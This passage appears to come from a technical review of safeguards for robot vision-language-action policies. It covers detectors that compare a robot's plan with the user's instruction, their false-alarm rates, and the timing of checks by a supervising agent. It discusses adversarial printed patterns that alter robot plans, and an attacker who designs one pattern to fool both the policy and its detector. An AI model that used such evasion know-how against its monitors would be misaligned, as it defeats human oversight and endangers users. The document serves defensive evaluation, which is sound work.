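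The agent can also control the robot directly, but this is slow. GPT-6 Astra succeeded this way in 78% of episodes with constant drift and 84% with random drift. It took a median of 2.1 minutes per success, compared with 55 seconds for RoboThink, and used about 150 times as many input tokens.

### A small detector for wrong plans

Huang and colleagues built and tested a check that compares the robot's plan with the user's instruction. Their attack uses a printed pattern in the scene to change the plan but not the instruction, so a mismatch between the two should expose it. For InstructVLA, a small text model measures how similar the written subtask is to the instruction. For GraspVLA, a separate object detector finds the object named in the instruction, and the check compares the detector's box with the policy's. For MolmoAct, the check compares the drawn path with the detector's box.

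| Plan | Normal plans accepted | Attacked plans rejected | Time per check | GPT-5: normal accepted | GPT-5: attacked rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructVLA's sentence | 86.1% | 91.9% | 3 ms | 95.5% | 100% |
| MolmoAct's path | 77.0% | 87.4% | 114 ms | 82.8% | 79.4% |
| GraspVLA's box | 87.0% | 92.5% | 202 ms | 75.0% | 93.8% |

The checks are fast enough to run on every plan, but they reject between 13% and 23% of normal ones. Suppose an attacker has altered one plan in a hundred. With the rates for InstructVLA, the share of alarms that are genuine is

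$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.919}{0.01 \times 0.919 + 0.99 \times 0.139} \approx 6\%$$

A robot that stopped at every alarm would usually be stopping unnecessarily. Huang and colleagues report how often the detector was right, but not whether a robot could recover and finish the user's task after a rejection.

An agent that checks only the plan also misses the robot's motion, so an attacker could try to alter the actions directly. This worked poorly in Huang and colleagues' simulations. Patterns optimized only for the actions achieved the attacker's goal in at most 9.7% of trials, compared with 34% to 76% for patterns that targeted both the plan and the actions.

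### Plans that rightly depart from the wording

Most of the instructions in the detector's test were as plain as "pick apple", so the normal plans stayed close to the user's words. Household requests would be harder to check, because a detector that relies on a similarity score could easily reject a necessary first step, such as moving an orange off the apple, or a plan that correctly interprets an indirect request.

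RoboThink's agent handles some of these cases because it can interpret an indirect request and has images of the scene. When the agent only rewords the user's request, the robot keeps its progress. But the wrong-goal tests didn't include a necessary first step that looks like a different task. If the agent mistook moving the orange for an error, the robot would retrace its path, receive "pick up the apple" again, and probably reach for the orange again.

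### Missed errors and delays

A robot that competently does the wrong task is harder to detect than one that drops an object. In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) trained a model to detect such mismatches by pairing recordings with instructions for similar tasks, such as lifting a red block instead of a blue one. In simulation, it caught 87% of the mismatches and wrongly flagged 6% of the correct recordings. On real footage, it caught 79% but wrongly flagged 30%. The model judged whole recordings, and an agent that must intervene early has less footage to judge.

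A checker may not need access to the policy's internal state. When Srivastava and Aqlan changed OpenVLA's instruction mid-task, a classifier that used only the camera image and the new instruction detected 85% of the trials in which the robot failed to comply. A classifier with access to OpenVLA's internal state detected 88%.

Each call to RoboThink's agent takes about 8 seconds, during which the robot holds still. The median time to success under drift was 55 seconds, most of it spent waiting. Calling the agent less often saves time but leaves longer gaps between checks. A gap of forty commands is about a third of a typical Goal episode, long enough for an arm to grasp the wrong object. *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (2026) describes checks triggered by a grasp or a release. This could be a better use of a slow checker, although a check after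 the grasp can't prevent the arm from grasping the wrong object.

The agent's false alarms about drift also lowered success in undisturbed episodes from 96% to 89%. This loss disappeared when the developers called the agent only after a failed attempt, which they could do because the simulator reported the failure and reset the scene. With a real robot, checking only after a failure would be too late to prevent a mistake such as handing over the knife.

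### When both models are misled by the same image

RoboThink's agent and its policy both use the front camera, so a printed pattern, or a hammer that looks like a screwdriver from that angle, could mislead both. Huang and colleagues' text check uses no image, so it avoids this problem but would miss the error in Zawalski and colleagues' hammer trial, where the text named the right tool.

The box check could catch that error only if its detector identifies the screwdriver correctly in the same image. The check rejected 92.5% of the plans altered by patterns designed to fool GraspVLA. An attacker who knew about the detector could design a pattern to fool both models, and Huang and colleagues report no test of this.

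The agent can handle drift without the camera. A text-only model given only the table of commanded and actual movements raised success from 9% to 78% under constant drift and from 42% to 76% under random drift. But the table can't show which fruit the hand is approaching, so checking the goal would need another source, such as a second camera or a sensor that identifies the object in the gripper.
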